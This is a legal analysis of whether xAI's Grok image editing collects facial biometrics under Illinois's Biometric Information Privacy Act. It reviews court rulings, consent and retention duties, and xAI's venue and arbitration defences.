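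But Facebook did use face signatures to recognise people whose templates it had stored. The signature from Zellmer's face could not identify him, probably because Facebook had no template of him to compare it with. If so, whether data can identify someone depends partly on what else the company holds. A person who edits several selfies from one account, perhaps one linked to an X profile with his picture, gives xAI more to compare than Facebook had for Zellmer.

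The Ninth Circuit's decision doesn't bind courts in Illinois, and the law professor Eric Goldman noted that the Ninth Circuit is not ordinarily viewed as the leading expert on an Illinois statute. In *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit* (2024), he wrote that BIPA litigation would slow down a lot if other courts followed the ruling, and that a higher court might eventually have to settle the issue if they disagreed.

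#### A reading that requires no identification

A year before the Ninth Circuit ruled, a California trial judge took the opposite view in *Colombo v. YouTube, LLC* (2023). YouTube's Face Blur feature lets creators hide chosen faces in their videos. The plaintiff alleged that the feature scanned every face in a video and stored each scan under its own "faceId". He made a similar claim about a tool that picks still images containing faces to advertise a video. YouTube objected that he had alleged no facts showing that the data could identify anyone.

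Judge James Donato held that this did not matter, because the legislature had defined "biometric identifier" as a list that included scans of face geometry, and the plaintiff had alleged such scans. This is the most favourable reading for Wilson, because he would not have to show that Grok's data could identify him. But the Ninth Circuit has since rejected it for the federal courts of California. A judge in Illinois could still adopt it, though the rulings by Chang and Harjani support the opposite reading.

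#### The voiceprint claims against Meta

Another federal judge in California, Susan Illston, has since applied the capability test to voice recordings. Natalie Delgado, a Facebook user in Illinois, alleged that Meta collected her voiceprint when she used audio features on Facebook and Messenger. Meta asked for summary judgment, arguing that it had only recordings and had never used them to identify her. Illston refused in May 2026, and the court unsealed her decision on 25 June. MLex's *Meta may be capable of identifying people based on voice recordings* (2026) reports that she found a genuine factual dispute over Meta's capabilities.

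Delgado had produced evidence that Meta could connect recordings to people through their accounts and systems that estimate probable matches, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create*. Illston also rejected the argument that there is no voiceprint until a user has enrolled by formally submitting a voice sample under a name. She declined to specify exactly when a recording becomes a voiceprint.

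Meta then sought an immediate appeal, arguing that recordings do not become biometric just because a company has an unused technical ability to convert them into another kind of data, as MLex reported in *Meta files reply in support of quick appeal in US case* (2026). Illston denied the request in July, reasoning that the Ninth Circuit had already supplied the legal standard, according to MLex's *Meta fails to get quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026).

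Her rulings do not bind an Illinois court, and Meta's objection is strong when applied to pictures. Anyone who stores a clear photo of a face could run recognition software on it. If that possibility were enough, stored photographs would count as biometric identifiers, and the exclusion of photographs would have very little effect. A workable test has to depend on what the data already computed can do, not on what a company could compute next.

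An Illinois state court has considered data of that kind in a case about Siri, Apple's voice assistant. When it certified a class, the court accepted as plausible the allegation that Siri's speech recognition generates "feature vectors" that can identify a speaker from anything the person says, as Duane Morris' *Illinois State Court Grants Certification Of BIPA Class* (2026) explains. Like image embeddings, feature vectors are numbers that software computes for one purpose but that might also identify a person. The ruling does not bind a federal court, and the Siri plaintiffs still have to prove the allegation.

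### Networks that record no distances

The word "geometry" suggests explicit distances between facial features, which early face recognition software stored but modern networks do not. If the Act covers only scans that record such distances, it might not apply even to today's dedicated face recognition systems, let alone Grok.

Donato faced this question in May 2018, in the class action over Facebook's Tag Suggestions. The two sides' experts disagreed about whether the software scanned facial geometry, and he declined to decide the point himself. Maatman, Donoho and Zmick, in *Illinois Federal Court Rejects Class Action*, quote him calling it "a quintessential dispute of fact for the jury to decide". He did reject the idea that the statute requires explicit measurements of distance or angle, since in everyday use "geometry" can simply mean an arrangement of parts. Facebook settled before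 a jury heard the case, and Donato's ruling does not bind courts in Illinois.

Maatman and his co-authors, lawyers at Duane Morris, which defends companies, argue that Harjani's decision about PhotoDNA makes such claims harder. They say he held that a scan of face geometry means mapping and recording a person's distinct facial measurements, but in the opinion he used those words only to describe what Rivera had alleged against Google, as an example of a complaint with enough detail. They also present the statement that PhotoDNA "is not facial recognition software" as the court's finding, when it is part of the opinion's account of X Corp.'s argument.

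The narrow reading has support in the text. The legislature wrote "scan of hand or face geometry" when it could have written "scan of a hand or face", so the word "geometry" should add something to the meaning. The product manager's evidence in Zellmer's case that the numbers revealed no geometric information would help a defendant who argued for this reading, although the Ninth Circuit decided the case on whether the numbers could identify a person.

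One argument for the broad reading is that a network that tells faces apart must respond to differences in their shape, whether or not an engineer can say which number records the width of the nose. Another is that the narrow reading would exempt a company because it had switched to a more accurate technology. Chang and Gottschall both refused to tie the Act to the methods of 2008. The legislature left the phrase unchanged when it amended section 10 in 2024, by which time neural networks were already standard in face recognition. Legislators may have thought the phrase covered the new systems, or they may not have considered the matter.

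The broad reading seems more likely to prevail for a face template from a network trained to tell people apart. Embeddings from a general model are a harder case because they mix the face with everything around it. Even a judge who accepts that "geometry" doesn't require explicit distances could doubt that a match based on someone's haircut involves face geometry.

### What a complaint about Grok has to allege

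Padilla's reported allegation that Grok automatically "captured biometrics" would probably not by itself survive a motion to dismiss, because it is the kind of conclusion Harjani refused to accept. The full complaint may well contain more.

Harjani compared Martell's complaint with others that had survived, which indicate the level of detail judges expect. A McDonald's customer alleged that the chain's AI voice assistant extracted the pitch, volume and duration of her speech, and that McDonald's used the data to identify individuals. A plaintiff suing Onfido, which checks identity documents, alleged that its software extracted a numerical representation of the face on an identity card and another from a photo, then scored their similarity. The complaint against Clearview AI described measurements such as the shape of the cheekbones and the distances between the eyes, nose and ears.

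Results are less predictable when a tool, like Grok, isn't meant for recognition. Maatman and colleagues list two dismissals of suits over virtual try-on tools, which show a shopper's face with glasses or make-up added. They also list two suits that continued, one over software that checks passport photos for CVS and another over a device that checks for fevers and face masks. In July 2026 the Seventh Circuit revived a suit against the eyewear seller Gunnar Optiks, but Quarles' *Seventh Circuit Narrows BIPA Healthcare Exemption* shows that the court decided the appeal on BIPA's separate exclusion for health care.

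Under the capability test, a complaint about Grok would be on reasonably firm ground if it gave facts to support each of these allegations:

- Grok's software locates the face in an uploaded photo or otherwise processes it as a face.
- The resulting data reflect the shape or arrangement of that person's features.
- Those data could distinguish the person from others, alone or combined with accounts and pictures that xAI holds.

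The complaint would have to allege distances, angles or landmarks if "geometry" requires explicit measurement, but not under Judge Donato's reading in the YouTube case.

In the Samsung case, the Seventh Circuit acknowledged that customers know far less than manufacturers about how products work, but it still required them to plead facts and suggested drawing on patents and other public disclosures. Delgado's complaint against Meta had cited a patent on identifying users by voiceprint and a privacy notice stating that voice recordings "may be used to identify you when you use relevant features", according to Biometric Update's *Takeaways from recent Meta BIPA decision*. Illston allowed the claim to proceed in 2024. Courthouse News reports that she required Delgado to allege that the data made Meta capable of determining her identity, but not that Meta had done so.

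A vaguer privacy policy would help a plaintiff less in Illinois. Samsung wrote in its policy that it "may collect" biometrics, and the Seventh Circuit found in *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America* that this did not show Samsung had collected the data in question. That reasoning does bind federal trial courts in the state. A similar sentence in xAI's terms would help Wilson only if he could connect it to uploaded selfies.

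Published tests of Grok could fill part of the gap. A plaintiff could quote the facial proportions that Grok-4 gave when Sony and colleagues asked it to compare faces, and at this stage a judge must draw reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour. But their test does not show that Grok does the same when someone asks it only to change a shirt.

### What they would have to prove later

After discovery, a plausible allegation is no longer enough. Zellmer lost because he had no evidence to contradict the product manager's account of what face signatures could do. xAI might give a similar account of Grok, for example that its numbers represent the whole image, and that xAI deletes them quickly and never compares them with other people's data. The plaintiffs would need engineering records or an expert's tests to rebut it.

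Records showing that xAI used a face detector or landmark finder, or stored face templates, would make it much easier for the plaintiffs to prove a scan of face geometry, even if xAI used those tools only for safety checks. Without such records, an expert could run many pairs of photos through the encoder that handled the uploads and measure how often its embeddings match the right person. Repeating the test with photos cropped tightly to the face would show how much of the result depends on the face itself.

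The expert would also have to say what level of accuracy is enough, and the rulings on capability do not set one. Published results for general models vary so much with the photos and the threshold that each side could find support in them. The Onfido case helps the plaintiffs a little, because that company's software only compared two pictures of a supposed customer and did not have to identify a stranger among many people.

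How much a plaintiff can learn in discovery depends on how broadly the judge defines capability. In a discovery order in *Delgado v. Meta*, Judge Illston objected when Meta limited its answers to technology it had set up to use on Illinois users' recordings. An Illinois judge who agreed with her could make xAI disclose tools it owns but does not normally run on selfies, while one who preferred Meta's view of unused capabilities might limit discovery to the systems that handled the uploads.

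The speed of deletion could become a separate issue. Facebook's face signatures lasted for a tiny fraction of a second, and the Ninth Circuit expressly did not decide whether making and almost immediately deleting such data counts as collecting it. If Grok deletes its embeddings as soon as it finishes an edit, xAI could raise that question in Illinois.

### Keeping a likeness through an edit

The plaintiffs' best argument is that if a man asks for a professional headshot and the result still looks like him, Grok must have taken information from the selfie that is particular to his face. A general description, such as a bearded man of about forty, would have produced a picture of someone else. This argument is better than Martell's because PhotoDNA could hash a picture without treating a face differently from a tree, while an image editor needs information about a particular person's features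 to redraw them. The plaintiffs' argument is strongest when the user asks for a new angle, which the model cannot produce by copying pixels.

The best answer is that an ordinary photograph contains the same distinctive information, and BIPA excludes photographs. An editing model works from an encoded copy of the picture, and xAI could argue that this copy is still a picture in another format, much as a JPEG stores a photo as numbers. Recognition software may identify the person in the edited image, but it can do that with any clear photo, and it has to compute its own template first.

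A nonbinding aside by the Seventh Circuit gives this answer some support. In the Samsung case, Lee imagined someone tracing realistic portraits with a camera lucida, an optical drawing aid, and suggested that the drawings might fall within the exclusion for photographs. If so, an accurate record of a face's proportions is not automatically a biometric identifier.

This answer works well for an edit that adds a hat and copies the face below it almost unchanged. It would be much weaker if xAI had built a component to preserve identity, like the face template that the portrait tool InstantID feeds to its image generator. Chang and Gottschall both treated a template as separate from the photo it came from, and such a component would be hard to describe as another copy of the picture. A likeness in the output cannot show which design Grok uses, so a judge might accept it as one supporting fact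 in a complaint but find it insufficient alone.

Wilson's claim also covers selfies that users upload for analysis, but this argument does not apply to them. When someone asks Grok to comment on a photo, Grok replies in text, so there is no new picture whose likeness to the user could be evidence of what the software took from the user's face.

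## What xAI had to tell users and obtain from them

If Grok scans faces within the meaning of the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), section 15 required xAI to do the following for people in Illinois: (a) publish a schedule for destroying their biometric data, (b) give written notice and obtain a written release before collecting it, (c) not profit from it, (d) limit its disclosure and (e) protect it with reasonable care. Padilla's reported complaint about missing written consent fits (b) most directly, and his allegation that Grok keeps faceprints could support a claim under (a).

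### When a company collects or possesses data

The consent rule applies to a company that would "collect, capture, purchase, receive through trade, or otherwise obtain" biometric data. The other four duties apply to a company "in possession" of it. BIPA defines none of these words.

On 7 August 2026, the Seventh Circuit held in *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America* that possessing, collecting, capturing and obtaining data require some degree of control over the data itself. The court relied on Illinois rulings, including a 2023 decision in which the state's Supreme Court said the verbs in the consent rule mean "to gain control".

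Samsung's Gallery app scanned every saved picture for faces, and the plaintiffs alleged that users could not turn this off. They argued that because Samsung controlled the software, it also controlled the face templates. The court disagreed because the plaintiffs had not alleged that the templates left their devices, or that Samsung could access, modify or use them. Users could back up their photos to Samsung's servers until September 2021, but the court found no plausible support for the theory that the templates were backed up too.

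An Illinois appellate court had reached a similar result in 2022, in *Barnett v. Apple*. Apple's Touch ID and Face ID let people unlock a device with a fingerprint or a face, using mathematical representations stored on the device. The plaintiffs argued that Apple possessed this data because it owned the software. The court said their argument "equates the product with the company", and that the user herself captures her data with the tools Apple sold her. She could also turn the features off and delete the data, and nobody alleged that Apple kept a copy on its servers.

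Some federal judges had been more receptive to such claims. In 2021 one let *Hazlitt v. Apple*, a suit over Apple's Photos app, proceed on the theory that only Apple could access the faceprints stored on people's devices. Bilyk (2026), in *Apple can’t shake huge class action over Photos face scans*, reports that in June 2026 a judge in East St. Louis allowed a class action over the same app to advance. Two months later the Seventh Circuit considered the 2021 *Hazlitt* ruling and preferred the approach in *Barnett*.

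The Grok case differs from the Samsung and Apple cases because users send their photos to xAI, which processes them on its own computers. In a privacy notice for European users, xAI (2025) stated that it processes all their personal information in the United States, where it has its main data centres. Grok's models are also probably too large to run on an ordinary phone. Any face scan Grok makes would therefore exist, at least briefly, on machines that xAI operates.

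xAI's contract with users also gives it powers that Samsung's customers did not allege. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), dated 27 October and issued under xAI's newest name, SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, allow the company to copy, store and modify whatever people upload. Its staff may review the material for purposes such as improving the product. These clauses concern the photo rather than numbers computed from it, but they make it hard to describe Grok as a tool that only the customer controls.

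xAI could still argue, as the court reasoned in *Barnett*, that the user is the one who operates the tool. But *Bhavilai v. Microsoft*, a 2024 ruling that the Seventh Circuit also followed, turned on the difference between "providing the tool versus using the tool". Microsoft had supplied face-scanning software that ran on other people's computers. xAI runs Grok itself every time someone asks for an edit. The comparison with Samsung would be closer if Grok's phone app located faces before sending the photo, and the results of that step stayed on the phone.

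### Notice and a written release

Before a company obtains someone's biometric data, section 15(b) requires it to:

- inform the person in writing that it is collecting or storing the data;
- inform the person in writing of its specific purpose and of how long it will collect, store and use the data;
- receive a written release from the person.

The release may be "informed written consent" or an electronic signature, which the Act has expressly allowed since 2 August 2024. An electronic signature can be a "sound, symbol, or process" that a person adopts "with the intent to sign the record". A typed name or a click on a clearly labelled button would qualify.

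xAI could comply by showing a notice in the chat the first time someone attaches a photo. The notice would state that Grok is about to scan the geometry of any face in the picture, that xAI will use the scan only to make the edit, and that it will delete the scan within a set time, such as an hour. The user would have to press "I agree" before Grok did anything with the picture. If xAI also wanted to use the scans for training, the notice would have to include that purpose and how long the use would last. If the user asked Grok to analyze the photo rather than edit it, the notice would have to describe the analysis.

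The numbered sections of the October 2026 terms do not mention biometric data, facial scans or Illinois. The closest clause covers uploads that include "a person's image, likeness, voice, or other similar attributes" and gives xAI the same perpetual, irrevocable rights over those attributes as over the rest of the upload. xAI may exercise these rights "for any purpose". A user can learn from this that xAI may reuse his picture, but not that software will measure his face. Permission for any purpose is also nearly the opposite of the specific purpose that BIPA requires a company to state.

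The way people accept the terms is also a problem. According to SpaceXSI, a person agrees by accessing or using the service, and xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026), which took effect on 10 April, also treated use as acceptance. BIPA requires the person to execute a release, and few people intend a chatbot request to serve as a signature. Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says* reports that a California federal judge ruled that Grok's sign-up and chat screens do not give reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms. That dispute was about where a user could sue, but consent is hard to call informed if the user had no fair chance to notice the terms.

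xAI has a textual argument in reply. The definition of a written release lists an electronic signature as an alternative to informed written consent, so a click to accept the terms might be enough even if the user never read them. This would satisfy only the third requirement. xAI would still need to show that it gave both written notices.

The notice and the release must also come before the collection. The 27 October terms could not have covered the selfies in Padilla's complaint, because MediaPost reported the complaint on 12 October. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, lists another version dated 12 October. Someone who used Grok throughout 2026 may have uploaded photos under at least three versions, and xAI would have to rely on the one in force at the time of each upload.

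#### The privacy policy

A company could also put its notice about biometric data in its privacy policy. xAI's current policy is dated 11 October 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *User content used for model training* (2026). In an earlier policy, from December 2024, xAI (2024) wrote that, outside recruitment, "we do not aim to collect sensitive personal information", gave biometric data as an example, and asked users not to provide any. Its European notice of 2025 has almost the same sentence but refers to "biometric scans".

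A sentence like this is some evidence that xAI never meant to scan faces, but the company could hardly use it to show that users knew about a scan. The request to withhold biometric data would not answer the plaintiffs' claim either. Users send photographs, which BIPA does not count as biometric identifiers, and the plaintiffs allege that Grok turns those photographs into biometric data.

Even a clear notice in the privacy policy would not give xAI a release. In the October terms, xAI calls the policy important but adds that "it does not form part of these Terms". By using Grok, users "acknowledge" that the company may handle their information as the policy describes. A court could treat that as notice, but it is much less like signed consent to face scanning.

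#### Different routes to Grok

The October terms do not apply to Grok on X, where users must accept X's terms instead. One person can use both versions. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that on 23 and 24 December 2025 xAI introduced an "Edit Image" button on X that sent users to Grok's own website to make the edit. If xAI obtained a release only when people signed up on that website, it would miss those who use Grok inside X and those who use Grok without logging in, which the terms allow where that option is available. Asking for consent at upload would cover all of them.

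Companies that believe they don't scan faces may hesitate to ask for such a release, because the request could look like an admission. The Samsung ruling reduced this risk in Illinois, because the words "may collect" in Samsung's policy did not help the plaintiffs. xAI could tell users that Grok may process facial geometry, ask them to agree, and still deny in court that it does. It is less certain that such a hedged notice would satisfy a rule that requires a company to say data "is being collected".

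### The objection that users chose to upload their photos

A man who uploads a selfie and asks Grok for a professional headshot wants the software to work on his face, which can make his suing over it seem odd. A suit against Google over its Gemini chatbot has the same apparent weakness. Cities 92.9, a radio station, reports that the plaintiff, Adams, "willingly uploaded" a photo and told Gemini how to modify it. He alleges that Google still needed his written consent to scan his face and did not obtain it.

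People who willingly used biometric scanners brought many of the best-known BIPA cases. In the Samsung opinion, the Seventh Circuit listed several cases close to the Act's core. One plaintiff scanned her fingerprints at work to see her pay stubs, another clocked in with her hand, and a third paid at a cafeteria vending machine with a fingerprint. These people could see the scanner and knew what it was for. Their employers and suppliers still had to give written notice and get a release, because people can know that a machine is scanning them without knowing how long the company will keep the data.

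A person who uploads a selfie can see what the photo shows and decide whether to share it, but can't tell whether the software also makes a face template. The Illinois legislature distinguished photographs from scans of face geometry, so agreeing to share a photograph is not agreeing to a scan.

The wording of section 15 supports the plaintiffs too. Section 15(d) lets a company disclose biometric data without further consent when the disclosure completes a financial transaction that the person requested. The legislature wrote no similar exception into the consent rule for scans needed to provide a requested service. A company must obtain the release "first", even if the customer wants the result.

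The objection is stronger on other points. A user's instructions can help xAI argue that he, not the company, captured the data, although that argument is weak when the software runs on xAI's servers. The instructions also help determine whether Grok scanned the face at all, since changing the colour of a shirt should require little analysis of the face. And if xAI used the data only for the edit and deleted it a second later, the user would have learned little from the missing notice that he didn't already expect. Illinois law would still let him sue without proof of further harm, but a judge or jury might see the breach as technical.

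The same objection would help xAI much less if the company kept face data or trained its models on it, because asking for a headshot does not imply agreement to either. According to the July 2026 capture of the privacy policy, xAI may use people's information "to develop and improve our Service and to conduct research". Logged-in users can choose whether xAI trains on their content. ConductAtlas classifies this as an opt-out, so a person who never finds the setting has taken no action that a court could treat as a signature.

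### The friend in the picture

If the selfie also shows a friend who has never used Grok, and Grok scans both faces, section 15(b) requires xAI to notify the friend and obtain a release from them. xAI owes these duties to the "subject" of the data, whether or not that person is a customer.

xAI tries to deal with this by contract. Under the October terms, the uploader promises to have obtained every permission and consent that the company needs to use the content. He also agrees to cover its losses from claims that arise from what he uploads. The promise might let xAI recover money from the uploader, but it doesn't produce a document with the friend's signature. Only the subject or a "legally authorized representative" can sign the release, and holding the camera does not make someone a representative.

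Parents can normally sign for their children, so a mother who uploads a picture of her toddler could give a valid release if xAI asked her for one. A valid release is harder to obtain for teenagers with their own accounts. xAI's terms require users aged 13 to 17 to have a parent's permission, but a button that the teenager presses alone would not show that a parent had signed anything.

Complying for adults would be awkward in practice. xAI could ask the uploader to send the friend a link to a consent form, refuse to edit pictures with more than one face, or use a method that never scans the second face. A requirement this burdensome gives xAI a reason to argue that the legislature did not mean to cover ordinary image editing. But plaintiffs can point to other suits on behalf of people who never dealt with the defendant:

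- An Illinois court refused to dismiss a case against Clearview AI over faceprints that the company allegedly took without people's knowledge or consent, according to the ACLU of Illinois, a civil liberties group and one of the plaintiffs.
- The *Class Action Complaint* filed against Fireflies.AI in December 2025 alleges that its meeting assistant stores the voiceprints of everyone in a call once the host turns it on, including people who never had an account or accepted its terms.

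Clearview is the weaker comparison because it built a business on recognising strangers, while Grok's purpose is to edit or describe pictures. The Fireflies claim is closer because one person's choice to use an AI tool allegedly exposes everyone else present.

The Canadian commissioner's office found that the "Edit Image" button also worked on images posted by other X users. Someone could therefore send a stranger's portrait to Grok with a click. Padilla's complaint, as reported, concerns selfies that he uploaded himself, so his proposed class might not include friends or strangers whose pictures someone else submitted.

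### Keeping and destroying the data

Section 15(a) requires a company that possesses biometric data to have a written public policy with a retention schedule and guidelines for permanently destroying the data. The company must destroy the data once it has served its initial purpose, or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first. The company must follow its own schedule unless a valid warrant or subpoena prevents this.

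For an edited selfie, the initial purpose is probably complete when the user has the finished picture, or at the latest when the conversation ends, so the three-year limit would hardly matter. xAI's policy could comply with a single public sentence promising to delete any face scan as soon as Grok returns the result. A link beside the upload button would help, but the Act requires only that the policy be available to the public.

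xAI has published rules on deletion, but they mostly depend on what the user does. Under the October terms, private chats and any content that a user asks xAI to delete enter a queue, and deletion "may take up to 30 days". This is no schedule for selfies that nobody asks the company to delete. The terms also let xAI close an account after 120 days of inactivity, but do not promise that it will destroy the data when it does.

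The 2024 privacy policy was looser still, since xAI kept information for as long as it had "an ongoing legitimate business need". In the version dated 5 May 2026, xAI reserved the right to keep data beyond its usual periods if it received a court order (ConductAtlas, 2026). Another clause in that version let it keep data to "address and resolve requests and complaints" (ConductAtlas, *Retention extended for ongoing complaints*, 2026). Section 15(a) has an exception for warrants and subpoenas but none for customer complaints. These general clauses may be reasonable for chat messages but too open-ended for face scans.

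xAI could answer that it needs no biometric retention policy because it has no biometric data. If that is true, it is a complete answer. If Grok does make a scan but keeps it only for the seconds that an edit takes, the dispute would be about whether such brief control amounts to possession.

### Profit, disclosure and security

Section 15(c) bars a company in possession of biometric data from selling, leasing, trading or otherwise profiting from it. Unlike the rules on collection and disclosure, this one has no exception for consent. A sale of face scans would therefore be unlawful even if users had clicked a button in the chat to agree to it, or had accepted the broad, transferable licence in xAI's terms. To comply, xAI has to keep the data out of anything it sells.

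SpaceXSI's *CCPA Transparency Report*, which covers 2025, states that the company does not "sell" personal information as California's privacy law defines the term. That helps xAI, but BIPA also forbids companies to "otherwise profit" from biometric data. Plaintiffs could argue that xAI profits from face data when it charges for a subscription that includes image editing, or when it trains a commercial model on the data. There is good reason to doubt such a broad reading, because it would forbid many paid services that use biometrics even with their customers' signed consent. A claim would be much stronger if xAI gave another company access to face scans for money.

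Under Section 15(d), a company may disclose a person's biometric data only if the person consents, the disclosure completes a financial transaction the person requested, the law requires it, or the company receives a valid warrant or subpoena. The consent need not be a written release, so xAI could more easily obtain it through its terms or a short on-screen message. But users would still have to consent to the disclosure of biometric data, which they can hardly do without knowing that the data exists.

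The 2024 policy allowed xAI to share personal information with related companies and with suppliers of services such as cloud hosting and safety monitoring. It also allowed transfers during a merger or bankruptcy, the situation that worried legislators after Pay By Touch failed. If the shared data included face scans, sharing it with each recipient could raise a separate question under section 15(d). A picture that Grok posts publicly on X is less of a problem for xAI, because it is a photograph or something very like one, and posting it does not disclose any template that Grok may have computed while producing it.

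Finally, section 15(e) requires a company that possesses biometric data to protect it with the reasonable care usual in its industry. The protection must also be at least as strong as what the company gives other confidential and sensitive information, such as account numbers, passcodes and social security numbers. Users would not see most of this work on a chat screen, since it would consist of measures such as encryption, limits on which employees can open the files, and prompt deletion.

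In the October terms, xAI warns that it cannot guarantee security and that people provide data at their "own risk". The warning does not lower BIPA's standard, which requires reasonable care but not perfect safety.

xAI had a data-handling failure in July 2026, when a security researcher reported that its coding tool, Grok Build, was uploading much more of customers' code than its tasks required. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports that the uploads soon appeared to stop without users installing an update, and that the company promised to delete all user data uploaded before then. The incident involved code that could contain passwords, not selfies, so it is weak evidence about how xAI protects faces. A plaintiff with a claim under section 15(e) would need facts about the systems that store photos and any data computed from them, and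 the reported allegations against Grok are about missing consent rather than a leak.

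## Which court hears the case and which other defences apply

xAI could defeat or move the Illinois cases without any court deciding whether Grok scans faces. Its terms of service send users' disputes to Texas, choose Texas law and rule out class actions. Apart from the contract, xAI could argue that the relevant events happened outside Illinois, that Illinois courts have no power over it, that the plaintiffs suffered no real injury, or that the First Amendment or a federal internet law protects it. Which of these defences xAI will raise against Wilson or Padilla is still unclear.

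### The dispute clauses

SpaceXSI's terms of 27 October 2026 contain an arbitration clause that SpaceXSI's April terms lacked, and they differ in several smaller ways.

| | April 2026 | 27 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal court for northern Texas, or state courts in Wichita or Tarrant County | Federal or state courts in Wichita or Tarrant County |
| Arbitration | None | Only if the clause choosing the court is unenforceable |
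| Governing law | Texas | Texas |
| Class actions and jury trials | Waived | Waived where the law permits |
| Deadline for state-law claims | Two years | Two years and one day |
| Limit on xAI's liability | $100 or what the user paid, whichever is greater | The same, except for wilful misconduct or gross negligence |

ConductAtlas' *Class Action And Jury Trial Waiver* (2026) records that xAI's terms dated 12 October include arbitration, a private hearing before a decision-maker who is not a sitting judge, as a fallback. Under that clause, a retired federal judge would hear each person's claim separately in Tarrant County and could not issue an injunction. Two months before the date of those terms, a California judge had refused to enforce xAI's choice of Texas courts, and the clause may be a response to that ruling. It does not solve the underlying problem, because a user who never agreed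 to the terms never agreed to arbitrate either.

The deadline in xAI's contract could bar older claims. The Illinois Supreme Court held in 2023 that people have five years to sue under BIPA, but if the contract's deadline applied, a claim over a selfie uploaded in January 2025 would expire in January 2027. The October version of the contract adds a day to the deadline, probably because a Texas statute voids contractual deadlines shorter than two years.

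### How a court decides whether a user agreed

Courts usually enforce terms against someone who ticked a box to accept them, and usually refuse when a website merely links to them. Grok's approach, which lawyers call a sign-in wrap, falls in between. Its screens display a notice that users agree to the terms by continuing or by sending a message. Under the test that federal courts in California apply, such a notice binds a user who did not actually know about the terms only if it was reasonably conspicuous and the user then did something that clearly showed agreement.

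xAI failed that test in *Skaggs v. X.AI*. Austin Skaggs, a California resident, sued in May 2026, alleging that xAI disclosed private information from people's Grok queries to third parties. xAI asked to move the case to northern Texas. On 13 August Judge Beth Labson Freeman, of the federal court in San José, refused. PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid* (2026) describes the two screens she examined.

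Skaggs created his account in September 2025 on a black page with four buttons for signing up through X, email, Apple or Google. Below the buttons were a line for people who already had an account, then empty space, and at the bottom a light grey notice with white, underlined links to the terms. Freeman reasoned that a new user would probably stop reading at the line about existing accounts because it did not apply to them. She also thought that the white links hardly stood out from the light grey text.

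xAI argued that Skaggs had agreed again each time he typed a question. The chat page did have a notice to that effect, but it too was at the bottom, far below the query box, and its links were not underlined. xAI had described the notice as directly beneath the box, which Freeman called "patently untrue".

She accepted one of xAI's points, that someone who opens an optional account and keeps using it should expect some terms to apply, but this expectation could not make up for a notice that was hard to see. Goldman, in *Grok’s TOS Formation Failed*, called the design "clearly deficient, but in easily avoidable ways". He predicted that xAI would contest on appeal how Freeman had distinguished earlier rulings in favour of X and xAI.

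A second ruling came on 22 October, in a proposed class action by Devin Rose over the renewal of SuperGrok, xAI's paid subscription. Tech Times UK's *Grok Sued for $100 Million Over 9-Step Subscription Cancelation* (2026) reports that a California judge refused to send the case to arbitration because Rose did not have reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms when he registered for a free account. The judge did not decide whether xAI's renewal practices were lawful. The April 2026 version of the terms had no arbitration provision, so it is unclear which version xAI relied on.

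### Illinois users who saw other screens

Neither California ruling binds an Illinois judge, who would normally use Illinois contract law to decide whether a user had agreed to the terms, but the Seventh Circuit's approach is similar. In 2016 it refused to enforce an arbitration clause on the website of the credit bureau TransUnion, because the company had told customers, in the text by the button, that clicking it authorised TransUnion to obtain their credit information. In 2024 it enforced an arbitration clause against a customer of the hardware chain Menards, whose checkout page had a link to the terms near the order button.

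An Illinois user who signed up on the page that Skaggs saw could use Freeman's reasoning almost unchanged. But Skaggs used a mobile sign-up screen, and the laptop layout may have been different. Someone who used Grok without an account would have seen only the chat page. A SuperGrok subscriber may have seen another notice when paying, and the reported ruling for Rose covers only his free registration. xAI may also have redesigned its pages since August, and Goldman thought the necessary changes would be trivially easy.

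A plaintiff's admissions can matter as much as the layout. In June 2026 a New York judge enforced the clause choosing Texas courts against Ashley St. Clair, an influencer who had sued xAI in New York over sexualised images. Freeman distinguished that ruling partly because St. Clair had conceded that she saw the terms. In July, a federal judge in New York refused to pause the transfer of such a suit while the plaintiff sought help from an appeals court, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026). xAI had also sued St. Clair in Texas for breaching its terms by suing in New York, as Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026) records, and she called that suit "jurisdictional bullying".

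People who use Grok inside X are in a weaker position than Skaggs because X's terms cover them. CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone* reports that X's 2026 terms also send disputes to Tarrant County and restrict class actions. X has announced changes to its terms with notices that users had to dismiss. According to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026), xAI argued in the San José suit over deepfakes that three plaintiffs had each clicked "Got it" twice and kept using their accounts, and that three judges in the district had already enforced X's clause.

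The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that xAI had produced no screenshot of either sign-up screen and had not said which plaintiff saw which. They also pointed out that one plaintiff joined in 2009, when the terms did not bind users to future changes. X's earlier wins vary in weight. In *Doe v. X Corp.*, the judge relied on a banner that X had displayed for a month and on press coverage of the new terms. *Anthony Trupia v. X Corp. et al* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) followed *Doe*, but Trupia had not opposed the transfer.

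A claim on behalf of people who appear in other users' photos would largely avoid these contract defences.

### Terms changed during a lawsuit

The October terms apply to "pending and future disputes", regardless of when the events took place. xAI changes its terms by updating the date at the top of the page, and treats continued use as acceptance. If Padilla kept using Grok after he sued, xAI could therefore argue that he accepted the new arbitration clause and that it covers his existing case.

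A court may treat a company's promises as worthless if the company can rewrite the contract at will. Goldman describes an August 2026 decision in which a federal appeals court, applying Maryland law, refused to enforce an arbitration clause for this reason. The website operator could change the terms without telling anyone, and tenants accepted the changes merely by visiting the site. Texas law, which xAI's terms select, has a similar rule. In 2012 the federal appeals court that covers Texas struck down an arbitration agreement because the gym chain 24 Hour Fitness could change it retroactively.

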